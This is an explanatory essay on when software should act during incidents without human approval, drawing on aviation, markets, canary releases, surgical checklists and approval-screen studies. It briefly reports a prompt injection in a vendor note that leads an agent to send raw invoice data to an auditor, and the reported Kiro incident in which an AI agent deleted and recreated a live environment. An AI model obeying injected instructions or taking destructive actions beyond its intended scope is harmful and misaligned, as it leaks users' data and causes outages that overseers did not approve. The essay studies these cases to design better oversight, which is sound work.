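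TCAS has to give its instructions early, so many of the aircraft would have missed each other anyway, and the figure doesn't mean that a quarter of pilots nearly caused a collision. Some pilots could probably see the other aircraft and judge that it was no threat, and they might have been right about the aircraft they saw. But relying on sight is risky, because a pilot can pick out the wrong aircraft, and moving the wrong way defeats the coordination between the two aircraft's TCAS systems.

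The figures also show that a five-second approval can add little. Pilots contribute to the decision only if they sometimes disobey, and disobeying requires a good reason that takes no time to check. Since 2009, Airbus has offered an autopilot that can avoid this problem by flying the TCAS manoeuvre itself, though the pilots can still disconnect it.

### Taking the controls from a fighter pilot

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, goes further by taking the controls without waiting for the pilot's approval. The US Air Force began using it on F-16s in 2014, after decades of development with NASA and Lockheed Martin, which builds the aircraft. Pilots had been flying working aircraft into the ground because they were disoriented or distracted, or had passed out in a hard turn. According to Lockheed Martin, such crashes caused about three-quarters of F-16 pilot deaths.

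The system combines the aircraft's position with a stored map of the terrain. It continually predicts the path the aircraft would take if it rolled upright and pulled up hard at that moment. The system takes over only when that path is about to touch the terrain. It rolls the wings level, pulls up at about five times the force of gravity, and then gives back control. A conscious pilot can override it.

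In 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out during a turn at more than eight times the force of gravity. The F-16 rolled over and dived. The instructor, in another aircraft, shouted over the radio to recover, but the student couldn't hear. The jet's automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) began the recovery without waiting for approval, which the unconscious student couldn't have given. The student then woke up in time to take over.

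By the early 2020s the Air Force credited the system with saving at least ten pilots. Each recovery began only moments before it would have been too late to escape, so most of the aircraft would probably have crashed without it. Comparable evidence is harder to find on *nuisance activations*, in which the system takes over when the pilot didn't need help. A count of saves excludes them, so it can't be used to calculate a false-alarm rate.

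The designers treated nuisance activations as a safety problem in their own right. Fighter pilots fly low on purpose, and a sudden pull-up could ruin an attack or expose the aircraft to enemy fire. Pilots would also switch off a system that kept interrupting them, and it could then prevent no crashes. The designers therefore set three requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Waiting until the last moment to act also makes it much easier to tell a deliberate dive from an accidental one, since hardly any pilot would deliberately go that far.

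### Which incident automation qualifies

Emergency cooling, TCAS and Auto GCAS deal with very different dangers, but they have three things in common. Each reacts to a narrow set of conditions that engineers have tested at length. Its response is known to be safe in nearly all of those conditions, and it has to respond before a person could reliably work out what is wrong. The table applies these three criteria to some automated changes that companies make during incidents.

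| Automated change | Narrow, tested trigger | Known safe action | Too urgent for human diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart one crashed copy of a program that runs in many copies | Yes | Usually | Often |
| Replace a dead database with an up-to-date standby nearby | If several independent checks agree | Usually | If the service can't tolerate minutes offline |
| Move a database to a distant region | Often not | Only if the applications can work with it there | Sometimes |
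| Disconnect one office laptop that is encrypting its files | If the company has tested it on normal activity | Usually | Yes |
| Disconnect a hospital's main records server for the same reason | If the hospital has tested it on normal activity | No | Yes |
| Run a repair that an AI agent has just written | No | No | Varies |

Whether software can safely act without approval depends on the limits placed on it as well as on the type of change. Restarting one copy of a program is safe because the other copies carry the load. If a bad release is crashing every copy, restarting them repeatedly may take the whole service down, so the software should stop after a few attempts and call somebody. Disconnecting one infected laptop can do little harm, but a program that disconnects 5,000 laptops because of a faulty update to the security software can shut down a company.

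A repair that an AI agent writes during an incident fails the first two conditions, however capable the agent is, because nobody can have tested it. The same agent could safely act alone when it chooses from a short list of repairs that engineers have tested for that fault. Engineers then make some of the judgements before the incident, when they write the list, and they can do that work awake and without customers waiting.

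ONR's rule that operators may start protection but not stop it is harder to copy. It works because adding cooling water unnecessarily is nearly always safer than failing to add it when it is needed. With a database, neither failing over nor waiting is reliably safer, but a company can create a safer option, for example by having the software stop all changes to the database while customers can still read the site. Craigslist accepted a similar read-only period while it waited for a person.

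The hospital server is the hardest case in the table because disconnecting it is too dangerous to leave to software, yet a person has too little time to decide. A doctor or an engineer asked to approve the disconnection within 30 seconds would have about as little information as the Tupolev's crew had. When operators can't meet a deadline, ONR's answer is to change the plant, usually by fitting something bigger to give them more time. The hospital could similarly keep a recent, read-only copy of its records on a separate network. Staff could then look up a patient's allergies with the main server disconnected, so the software could disconnect it at once.

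## What a pause does without a human decision

Software can wait for a fixed time, check again and then follow a rule, rather than acting at once or waiting for a person. This would have been enough to handle GitHub's 43-second network break.

A pause can help in three ways. A fault may clear by itself, but this helps only if the software checks again when the pause ends. New evidence may arrive, but only if something produces it during the pause. People may reconsider, but only if they know about the change and use the time to think about it.

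### Five seconds in the flash crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, in what is now called the flash crash, US share prices plunged within minutes and recovered most of the loss almost as quickly. Much of the trouble began in E-mini futures, contracts that traders use to bet on the S&P 500 index of large American companies.

The *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, by the US futures regulator (the CFTC) with the Securities and Exchange Commission, traces the events second by second. At 2:32 p.m. a large investor started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed trading firms bought contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other. This raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster. In the four and a half minutes before 2:45:28, the price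 fell by more than 5%, and the buy orders waiting in the market shrank to less than 1% of the morning's level.

Software at the futures exchange, CME, then calculated that the next trades would set off a chain of automatic sell orders and push the price past a set limit. It stopped matching buyers with sellers for five seconds but kept accepting new orders. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

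Five seconds is too short for most people to reconsider anything. The regulators' staff found that selling pressure eased during the halt and more buyers came in. The shortage of buyers ended, but the original cause of the fall remained, because the investor's program kept selling until about 2:51, while prices were rising. The orders that arrived during the halt also gave traders new evidence of what others would pay.

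This was a single event, and prices might have stopped falling without the halt. A committee advising the two regulators thought the halt had worked well. But according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, the committee warned that five seconds might not be enough if major news caused the fall. Trading software can refill an empty list of orders in that time, but five seconds is too short for anyone to work out how news such as a bank failure should affect share prices.

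### Do longer halts calm a market?

American stock exchanges also halt the entire market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close. A 13% fall brings another 15-minute halt, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day. These rules, known as circuit breakers, stopped the market four times in March 2020, as the Covid-19 pandemic spread.

The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), written by a group of exchanges with advisers from large trading and investment firms, concluded that those halts had apparently calmed the market without causing harm, because prices fluctuated less after trading resumed. However, three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening, when trading is often turbulent, so prices would probably have settled somewhat anyway.

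The halts also didn't stop the falls. The market closed 7.6%, 9.5% and 12% down on the first three days, below the level that had triggered each halt. It recovered above that level only on the fourth day, when it closed 5.2% down. The 15-minute halts didn't change the pandemic that investors were reacting to.

The futures exchange later changed its halt so that index futures start trading again five minutes before shares do, which gives share traders some fresh prices to go by.

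Critics of circuit breakers worry that investors will rush to sell before a halt. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models a market with and without a circuit breaker. Investors in the model know that they won't be able to sell during a halt, so some sell as the market nears the trigger. Their selling pushes the price down and makes the halt more likely, which economists call the *magnet effect*. Trading in E-mini futures from 2013 to 2020 broadly fitted the model, with price swings and trading volume rising as the market approached the trigger. But the market approaches the trigger by falling, and large falls tend to be turbulent even without a circuit breaker, so it is hard to tell from the data how much the circuit breaker contributed.

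Other researchers have found the opposite. Clapham (2018), in *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers*, found that trading slowed as prices neared the trigger, whether or not traders knew where it was. According to *Circuit breakers and market quality*, traders also held back just before the halts of March 2020. Those halts are a poor test, though. On 16 March the market crossed the 7% threshold one second after it opened, so traders had almost no time to panic beforehand. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found larger price swings immediately after trading reopened, but also more buying of the shares that had fallen most.

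The clearest failure was in China, which introduced a circuit breaker in January 2016. A 5% move stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move stopped it for the day. After the first halt, investors knew that a further fall of two percentage points would lock them in until the next morning. DW's *China shares trade suspended* reports that on 7 January the market fell that far one minute after the pause. The regulator dropped the rule that evening, four trading days after introducing it. Its spokesman said the circuit breaker was not the main reason for the slump, but that its "negative effect" had outweighed the positive one, according to Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016).

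*The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* is Vereckey's interview with Hui Chen, who led the modelling study. Chen says a trigger should be well outside the market's normal movements, and regulators should look for direct signs that trading has broken down instead of relying on price alone. Chen saw no obvious signs of a breakdown as the American market approached its triggers in March 2020, and thinks the market would probably have been fine without the halts.

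Engineers may also rush to make changes before a pause they know is coming. If a company announces during an outage that it will freeze all changes at 4:00 a.m., somebody may push through a half-tested repair at 3:55. A pause that applies separately to each proposed change gives people less reason to rush, because proposing a change earlier doesn't avoid the pause.

### Making the pause produce evidence

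Software companies often use a pause to gather evidence about a change. In a *staged release*, a tool installs the change on a small share of machines (the canary), waits while measurements accumulate, and compares those machines with similar ones still running the old version. If the new version is clearly worse, the tool withdraws it. Otherwise, it installs the change on more machines.

Google's *Canarying Releases* lists three requirements for a canary release: a way to install the change on only part of a service, a way to judge whether the change is good or bad, and a connection between that judgement and the release process. Comparing the changed machines with unchanged ones keeps the tool from attributing a network fault that slows the whole site to the new version, since the fault affects both groups.

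Waiting also does less harm when the release has reached few customers. If a release breaks every order but reaches only 1% of customers, it loses about as many orders in ten minutes as a full outage would in six seconds.

A small group, however, produces evidence slowly. Suppose the online shop handles 60,000 requests a minute and sends 1% of them, or 600, to the machines with the new release. Normally one request in 1,000 fails. In ten minutes a healthy release will produce about six failures, though by chance it may produce three or nine. If the tool withdraws any release that reaches 11 failures in that time, it will wrongly withdraw about 4% of healthy ones. A release that doubles the failure rate will produce 12 failures on average, and the tool will catch it about 65% of the time.

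The table repeats this calculation for other waits. Each limit is the lowest that would withdraw fewer than 5% of healthy releases.

| Wait | Failures expected if healthy | Withdraw at | Catches five times the failures | Catches double | Catches 10% more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.6 | 3 | 58% | 12% | 3% |
| 10 minutes | 6 | 11 | Over 99% | 65% | 7% |
| 1 hour | 36 | 47 | Over 99% | Over 99% | 14% |
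| 1 day | 864 | 914 | Over 99% | Over 99% | 88% |

A ten-minute pause is plenty of time to detect a disaster, but is almost useless for detecting a 10% rise in failures. Spotify's *What is a Canary Release?* gives similar advice. It recommends using the first stage, which usually lasts from a few hours to a day, to find acute problems such as a fivefold rise in crashes, and larger, later stages to find subtler harm.

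These results depend on the number of requests, so a shop with a tenth of the traffic needs to wait ten times as long. A shop may have the same problem at 3:30 in the morning, when most of its customers are asleep. It could send 10% of requests to the new release instead of 1%, but a bad release would hurt ten times as many people.

New Relic's *Canary deploys best practices* summarises the "triangle of canarying" from a 2018 conference talk by the engineer Štěpán Davidovič, in which engineers balance the length of the wait, the size of the canary and the choice of measurements. More measurements can reveal more kinds of fault, but they also cause more false alarms. If a tool checks 20 unrelated measurements and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a healthy release will set off at least one alarm 64% of the time.

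Heavy traffic doesn't reveal every fault sooner. A program that slowly uses up memory may run well for six hours and then crash, however many requests it handles in the first ten minutes. The comparison can also fail if both groups share something that the change damages. For example, a new release might overload the main database and slow the old machines as much as the new ones, so the tool would detect no difference between them.

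There is little public evidence of how much harm staged releases prevent. *Canary analysis*, by Davidovich and Chamley, reports an estimate by Waze, the navigation company, that they can prevent a quarter of all its incidents. One of the two writers is a Waze engineer and the other works at Google Cloud, and their article is about a tool that Google helped to build.

During an incident, the method can work much faster because a successful repair makes a large difference. Suppose 40% of the shop's requests are failing and a tool tries a restart on 1% of the machines. If the next 20 requests to those machines all succeed, the restart has almost certainly helped, since the chance of that happening by luck is about one in 27,000. At 600 requests a minute, this test takes only two seconds. Checking for side effects still requires the longer waits in the table.

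A database failover is much harder to stage because all orders have to go to the same main database. Sending 1% of them to the standby would leave two databases with different orders, as happened at GitHub. But a company can restart one copy of a program before the other 49, or disconnect ten suspicious laptops before disconnecting 5,000. For changes like these, the company may learn more from a staged release than an engineer could by reading the proposal.

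### Giving people time to reconsider

The haste argument for checkpoints depends on people using a pause to think. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested something close to this with 199 people recruited online. For each pictured meal, participants had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and choose a lower-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI offered suggestions with explanations, but for a quarter of the meals it missed the main source of carbohydrate and gave bad advice.

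Some participants saw the advice immediately. Others used one of three designs meant to make them think. In one, a message claimed that the AI was processing the image, and the advice appeared after 30 seconds. In another, people saw the advice only if they clicked a button. In the third, they answered alone, then saw the advice and could change their answer. The table combines the results for the three designs and shows how well people identified the ingredient to remove.

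| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Advice delayed or withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Delaying or withholding the advice made people less likely to follow it when it was wrong, but they still did much worse on those meals than people who had no AI. Their accuracy over all the meals hardly changed, so they must have become less accurate when the advice was right. The averages imply a fall from about 72% to 67%, which is equivalent to more false refusals.

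That trade could still be worthwhile for failovers. In the earlier worked example, raising the catch rate by 16 percentage points would save 11.5 minutes of outage per proposal. Refusing five more good failovers in every hundred would add back about three minutes, and the wait would add half a minute, leaving a net saving of about eight minutes if the results carried over. They may not, because a quarter of the AI's suggestions in the experiment were wrong, compared with 5% of the failovers, and slowing people down did not help them find rare targets in Wolfe's experiments.

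Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between the three designs. The 30-second wait may have worked as well as the others, but the experiment was too small to establish that. The gain in the table can't be attributed to the wait alone.

The 30-second wait also came before the advice, so participants could look at the meal and form their own opinion first. An on-call engineer usually sees the recommendation before any timer starts. A delay at that stage gives the engineer time to look for problems, but also to find reasons why the software is right.

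The designs that made people think were somewhat less popular than immediate advice. People rated them as more complex, at 2.95 out of 5 compared with 2.64. Average trust and willingness to use the system were also slightly lower, though these differences could be due to chance. Across the experiment, the people who most liked and trusted the system tended to do worst when it was wrong. A company that chooses its approval screen by asking engineers what they prefer may therefore choose one that makes them more likely to miss errors.

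The benefit also varied between people. The share who got the whole answer right despite wrong advice rose from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy demanding mental work, and from 3% to 6% among the others, though the smaller rise could be chance. An engineer who has just woken up may not want to do demanding mental work, even if they usually enjoy it.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) takes up the same trade-off, applying such designs to plans that an AI proposes for writing tasks. It warns that too much disruption can increase people's mental load and make them perform worse. This is a particular risk during an incident, when stress may already have reduced the engineer's working memory.

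### Time-outs in surgery

Surgeons have tried pauses on a far larger scale. In 2008 the World Health Organization published a 19-item checklist for operating theatres. The team stops before the anaesthetic, before the first cut, and before the patient leaves the room. At the second stop, called the time-out, they confirm aloud the patient's identity, the operation and where on the body it will be done, and they check, for example, whether the patient has had antibiotics.

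In the first large study, published in 2009, eight hospitals around the world introduced a surgical safety checklist. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of patients, according to *Utilization of surgical safety checklists by urological surgeons in Germany*, and major complications fell from 11% to 7%. *Surgical checklists* reports a larger relative fall in deaths, 62%, in a study of emergency operations, where delay is more dangerous.

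In 2014 David Urbach and colleagues published a much larger comparison from Ontario, Canada. It covered about 109,000 patients before hospitals introduced the checklist and 106,000 afterwards, according to *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*. The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, which was not a statistically significant change.

The Ontario study had enough patients to detect a near-halving like the one in the eight hospitals. Its figures are compatible with anything from a fall of about a fifth to a very slight rise.

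Researchers have offered several explanations. The eight hospitals included some in poorer countries, and their patients initially died about twice as often, which left more room for improvement. Their staff also had training and knew that researchers were watching. Ontario's hospitals had to publish how often they used the checklist, and they reported using it in nearly every operation. Defenders of the checklist suspect that many teams ticked the boxes without having the conversation. Others find the original result implausibly large. The study compared patients before and after the checklist was introduced, without a comparison group of hospitals that didn't use it, so other improvements at the same time could have contributed.

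Results elsewhere fall in between. *Adherence to the cardiac surgery checklist decreased mortality at a teaching hospital* cites an Australian study in which deaths fell by 23%, and an Italian one in which deaths fell by 27% within 90 days of surgery but showed no difference within 30. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, includes an American one in which infections after bowel surgery fell from 24.1% to 11.5% while overall deaths did not change. The American study tested infections separately for several kinds of surgery, which made a striking result in one of them more likely to occur by chance.

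None of these studies isolates the effect of the pause itself. A surgical time-out gives people specific questions that somebody has to answer aloud. If it helps, that may be because the team discovered a missing dose of antibiotics or a nurse felt able to speak up. A timer that counts down while an engineer looks at an Approve button doesn't prompt a check or help anyone speak up. Surgery is therefore weak evidence that a pause without questions helps, and if the box-ticking explanation is right, even a pause with good questions can become a formality.

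### When a pause does harm

A pause is most dangerous when the damage accelerates. Suppose a malicious program is encrypting one laptop, and the number of affected laptops doubles every two minutes. After a ten-minute pause there are 32, and after 20 minutes there are 1,024. The best-wait formula is based on every minute of waiting doing the same amount of damage, so it would give far too long a wait here. A company could let software disconnect the first few laptops immediately and require it to pause only before disconnecting hundreds.

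Pauses can also interfere with each other. During the flash crash, automated systems at many trading firms stopped trading in individual shares when prices moved sharply, so that people could check whether the data were right. Each pause was sensible for the firm that made it, but when many firms paused together, buyers disappeared. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices over 60% away from those of minutes earlier, some at a penny a share. The exchanges later cancelled those trades.

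CME's five-second halt stopped buyers and sellers at the same moment, whereas the firms' own pauses removed buyers while sell orders kept arriving. Even the market-wide halts of March 2020 had a similar gap, because staff at the futures exchange halted trading manually after hearing the news on a conference call. Futures trading stopped about a minute after stock trading each time, and about 4,400 contracts traded during those delays across the four halts.

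Tools that repair online services can get stuck in a similar way. Suppose the shop's failover tool acts only after the main database has been unreachable for a minute, and a second tool restarts the database whenever it has been unreachable for 45 seconds. After each restart, the database responds briefly and then fails again, which resets the failover tool's timer. Each tool's rule is reasonable, but together they prevent the failover, and the shop stays offline until a person intervenes. The team would not have found this problem by testing each tool separately.

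A pause can also make people think that somebody has checked a change when nobody has. A log entry such as "review period ended, no objections" looks the same whether the engineer examined the standby or slept through the alert. Suppose engineers have ten minutes to veto a failover, see 60% of the proposals in time, and catch half of the wrong ones they see. The window then stops 30% of wrong failovers. If 5 in every 100 proposed failovers are wrong, an average of 3.5 still go ahead.

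That is an improvement, as long as nothing else changes. But if the team that maintains the failover tool believes an engineer reviews every proposal, it may test new versions less thoroughly. If the share of wrong proposals then doubles to 10%, seven wrong failovers in every 100 proposals will go ahead, compared with five when the software acted immediately and everyone knew nobody was checking.

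## What makes an approver more likely to catch a wrong change

A record of "no objections" means little unless the approver had a fair chance to object. Companies can improve that chance by requesting approval less often and putting better information in each request. They can also settle some decisions before an incident. Researchers have tested few of these choices directly, and almost none during a real incident.

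### Fewer requests

Suppose an AI agent asks the engineer for permission to read logs 50 times and then proposes the failover. In Anthropic's test, people became about 12 percentage points less likely to refuse a dangerous command over 50 requests. If the same happens to the engineer, letting the agent read logs without asking would save nearly nine minutes of outage per proposal in the earlier worked example.

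The real gain from cutting approval requests may be smaller. Yan's participants did no better when software cut their requests from 18 to 10 by asking only about doubtful actions. Eighteen requests may be too few to form a habit, in which case cutting requests mainly helps people who receive many.

To decide which requests to drop, a company can sort changes by how easily somebody could undo them and how much of the system they reach:

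| | Reaches one machine or a few customers | Reaches the whole service |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to undo | Restart one copy of a program: act, then tell someone | Change a setting on every server: try it on a small share first |
| Hard to undo | Wipe an infected laptop: ask | Force a database failover to a distant region: ask, or forbid it |

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* treats reversibility as the most important test, but a company has to check that it can actually undo the change. The paper would allow software to isolate a live machine without approval only if someone has already tested automatic restoration. GitHub's 2018 failover might have looked reversible because the old databases were intact, but within minutes the databases on each coast had changes that were missing from the other.

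Small changes can also add up to a large one. Software allowed to restart any single server could restart all of them within ten minutes. Malik (2026), in *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale*, describes AI agents that repair a large cloud network, with controls that limit how often they act and how many devices they can affect at once.

If a company stops requiring approval for some changes, nobody checks them beforehand. It can inspect a sample of them afterwards instead. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* hypothesizes that when there are many requests, this would catch more mistakes than requiring approval for each one, but it reports no test. Even if the hypothesis is right, finding a mistake afterwards helps only if someone can still undo it.

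### Approving a plan

People seem more willing to challenge a plan than a single command, since Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans. Approvers reading a plan can also spot a danger that isn't visible in any single step.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. A malicious instruction hidden in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called "report.csv", which it then asks to send to the auditor. The request seems harmless because the user has approved the auditor and the file name looks ordinary.

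The same problem can arise during an outage. It may be reasonable to stop copying orders to an overloaded standby, and later to move the shop to that standby, but doing both loses every order placed in between. An engineer who approves the two steps an hour apart may not connect them.

A plan for the failover could be to stop new orders, wait up to two minutes for the standby to catch up, and then switch, or give up if it hasn't caught up by then. The agents Malik describes write similar plans, with explicit signs of success and conditions for stopping. The engineer makes one decision and knows in advance what will happen if a step fails.

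Neither Malik nor Hossain and colleagues measured whether people catch more errors when they review plans. Plans take longer to read and can go out of date within minutes during an incident. The agent may also depart from the plan, as the invoice agent did. Approval should therefore cover only the steps and conditions the engineer saw, and the software should require new approval if either changes.

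### Stating the consequence

Hossain and colleagues also tested what an approval request should contain. They gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them harmful, and each volunteer used one of four screens. The first gave a short description of the action. The second added its exact details, and the third added the user's original instructions and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but organised them around the result. In the invoice example, it showed that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. This information appeared next to the user's restriction, with links to the supporting log entries, but the screen didn't indicate whether the action broke the rule.

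| Screen | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45% | 8% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details added | 57% | 10% | 23 seconds |
| Instructions and full log added | 68% | 13% | 39 seconds |
| Same facts, organised around the consequence | 76% | 14% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the information, and it is uncertain whether organising it helped further. After adjustment, people approved 7.9 percentage points fewer harmful requests with the fourth screen than with the third, but the plausible range runs from 19.7 fewer to 3.8 more. When the harm depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with each screen.

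If these rates applied to the failovers in the worked example, a short description would save about 27 minutes of outage per proposal and the fourth screen about 46, so the extra 17 seconds of reading would hardly matter. But the volunteers weren't handling an incident, and because half of the requests they saw were harmful, they were probably more suspicious than an engineer who rarely sees a wrong proposal.

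A tool also has to work out an action's consequence before a screen can show it. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records which files the agent used to create other files. In a test with 120 forbidden actions, it identified 107, missed seven, and marked the other six as having too little evidence to judge. A confidently worded but wrong summary could itself cause automation bias, and they haven't yet tested whether people would notice one.

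The monitor could also block actions without asking anyone. With blocking, one agent did something forbidden in 6 of 120 runs, down from 52, and another in 7, down from 58. Each agent completed four fewer of its 120 harmless tasks. Where software can recognise a forbidden action this reliably, asking a person about it adds little. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending people the cases that the monitor can't judge, with a note of what evidence is missing.

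An approver will check the evidence only if checking is quicker than investigating from scratch. In *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Al Faisal and colleagues (2026) describe spending 14 months in a university's security centre and building an AI assistant that investigates alerts. The assistant sets out its evidence the way the analysts would, and the researchers later added screenshots of the sources. Analysts reused more than 90% of its outputs in their final reports. This shows that they found the assistant useful, but not that they checked its evidence, because analysts who trusted it too much would also have reused its work.

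None of these studies tested whether it helps to tell the approver how the change could be undone. It probably would for a failover, because the engineer needs to know how long a mistake would last. A request might include the standby's 40-second lag, the number of orders that would be missing (about 300), and the six hours it would take to move back once customers had placed new orders on the standby. It should also include what the software will do if the engineer refuses.

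### A second person with different information

Two approvers who read the same frozen dashboard will often miss the same mistake. One could instead read the standby's logs while the other calls the payments team. Checking at the same time keeps the delay short, and if each reaches a view before hearing the other's, one person's mistake is less likely to mislead the other.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes a way to measure whether a checker is independent of whoever made the original error. A company could adapt it by dividing the second approver's miss rate on wrong changes that the first approver missed by the second approver's miss rate on all wrong changes. In the earlier shared-dashboard example, those rates are 71% and 30%, so the ratio is about 2.4. It would be 1 if the approvers were independent. A small team could make only a rough estimate, because a precise one would require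 many planted proposals.

Adding a second approver means waking another person. Each approver may check less carefully because they expect the other to find any problem, so it helps to give them different questions to answer.

### Rehearsal

On the rota described earlier, each engineer would meet a wrong proposal about once every ten years. In a quarterly drill with two wrong proposals and two good ones, each would see eight wrong ones a year. They would also quickly find out which proposals they had misjudged, as they rarely can in real failovers.

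The error rate was 18 percentage points lower among military aircrew who practised than among those who didn't. If drills raised the engineers' catch rate by that much, the company in the worked example would avoid about 156 minutes of outage a year. Four two-hour drills for six people would take 48 working hours. That would be worth the time for a busy company, but perhaps not for a small one.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends that reviewers regularly do the task without the software's help. It also recommends practising how to stop the automation and timing how long that takes. Drills can teach the wrong lesson, as training did at Three Mile Island, so a company should include in its drills correct failovers that look alarming and new faults that resemble familiar ones.

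### When nobody answers

A checkpoint needs a default for when the engineer sleeps through the alert. The company can choose it by comparing the expected losses of each option. In the worked example, the shop loses less by refusing every failover than by accepting every one, so it should stay on the main database by default.

The best default can change with the evidence. Suppose that when the standby has every recent order, only 2% of proposed failovers are wrong. Failing over would then lose about 29 minutes and refusing would lose about 59, so the software should fail over. If neither choice is safe, the software could let customers read the site but not place orders, and call another engineer.

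If a change goes ahead when nobody responds in time, engineers can still block it but no longer need to approve it, and they may start letting the timer run out instead of deciding. The company should record unanswered requests separately from approvals, because they show how often nobody reviewed the change.

### Limits agreed in advance

A company can also decide some cases before any request arises. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* describes an *action envelope*, a set of actions that software may take immediately, within limits that an accountable person has set. The actions must be reversible quickly enough for the organisation to tolerate a mistake. People can stop the software while it acts, and they audit a sample of its actions afterwards.

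For database failover, the head of operations might allow the software to act alone if all of these conditions hold:

- the new database is in the same region as the old one
- it is less than five seconds behind
- the software has confirmed that the old database can no longer accept orders
- nobody is working on the network
- there has been no other failover in the past 30 minutes

These limits still depend on human judgement, because someone has to decide how many lost orders are acceptable in exchange for a shorter outage. But they can decide during working hours, before an incident, when they can review past incidents and ask the payments team what would break, rather than leaving the on-call engineer to work it out just after waking.

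This works only if the limits determine whether a change is allowed, which the "ask first" rules that Yan's participants mostly chose do not. A mistake in the limits can also do more damage than one bad approval, because the software will repeat it in every incident where the limits apply. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* therefore recommends that only people change the limits, and that a record be kept of who widened them.

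Malik describes a similar system in a cloud network serving millions of customers. It saves each device's settings before changing them, checks the result, and restores the old settings if the repair fails. Malik reports that it resolved more than 90% of well-understood faults without human help. Fewer than 5% of its repairs were unnecessary, and these didn't affect customers. But Malik works for Microsoft's Azure networking group and doesn't give the number of incidents behind these figures.

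Malik's system blocks any repair that could affect too much of the network and passes it to a person. It also sends a person any incident that looks unlike earlier ones, along with its diagnosis and suggested actions. If its repairs for one kind of fault fail too often, it automatically loses some of its authority to handle those faults.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* is stricter about urgent cases. The software needs approval for any action outside the limits, and if there is no time to get approval, it may not take the action. A company that accepts this rule will sometimes have a service fail when the forbidden action would have saved it. It can reduce that loss by preparing a safe holding state, such as the read-only shop or the hospital's separate copy of its records.

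Software may also mistake an unanticipated incident for one it was designed to handle. In 2018, GitHub's failover tool treated a 43-second network break as the loss of a data centre. A rule to call a person about unfamiliar incidents wouldn't have helped, because the tool had matched this one to a case it was designed for. GitHub afterwards barred automatic moves between regions, a limit that works even when the diagnosis is wrong. Limiting what software may do is therefore safer than relying on it to diagnose the fault correctly.

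The people who handle the remaining cases still face Bainbridge's problem of fading skill, so advance limits make rehearsal more important.

### A simulation of 73 attacks

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) used a simulation to compare human review with automatic responses to 73 attacks on a company's systems. In one arrangement, a person reviewed every alert. In the other, an AI model immediately isolated the affected account or machine if it was at least 80% confident that an attack was under way, closed alerts it classified as harmless, and passed the rest to a person.

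Human review contained 32 attacks, at a median of 28.7 minutes. Automatic containment was faster, at a median of 8.9 minutes, and needed 6 human reviews a day instead of 76, but it contained only 17 attacks. Of its 16 automatic actions a day, 2 targeted legitimate activity that resembled an attack, such as an engineer's work during an incident. A mistake like that could lock out the person trying to repair the system.

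Speed could matter a great deal for an attack that spreads. If the number of infected laptops doubles every two minutes, one infected laptop becomes about 22 after 8.9 minutes and more than 20,000 after 28.7. Containing more attacks may matter more than containing them quickly when an intruder copies files slowly. The two medians also cover different sets of attacks, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much faster the software would have contained the same attacks.

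Canale simulated the reviewers' delays using working hours, so the comparison can't show how well a tired analyst would judge 76 alerts a day. The model in the comparison could both dismiss alerts and isolate machines, but a company could separate those powers. Letting software isolate a laptop but not dismiss an alert might keep much of the speed while missing fewer attacks. People would have more alerts to review, though, and the software would still isolate some machines wrongly.

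### Kiro and the missing approval

Human approval can stop a wrong change only if the change can't go ahead without it. In December 2025, an AI coding agent called Kiro was involved in an outage at Amazon's cloud business, AWS. By default, Kiro asks for authorisation before it takes any action.

The Financial Times reported in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter, that engineers had let Kiro make changes to a system that customers use to examine their costs. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. Employees told the newspaper that AI tools had the same permissions as the people operating them, and that the engineers hadn't needed the second person's approval that is normally required.

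Amazon blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. It called the event brief and extremely limited, affecting one service in one of its 39 regions, and said no customers had contacted it about the interruption. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer was using "a role with broader permissions than expected".

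The Financial Times also reported that another of Amazon's AI tools had caused an earlier outage. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", though the newspaper quoted the company as saying that the second incident hadn't affected a customer-facing AWS service.

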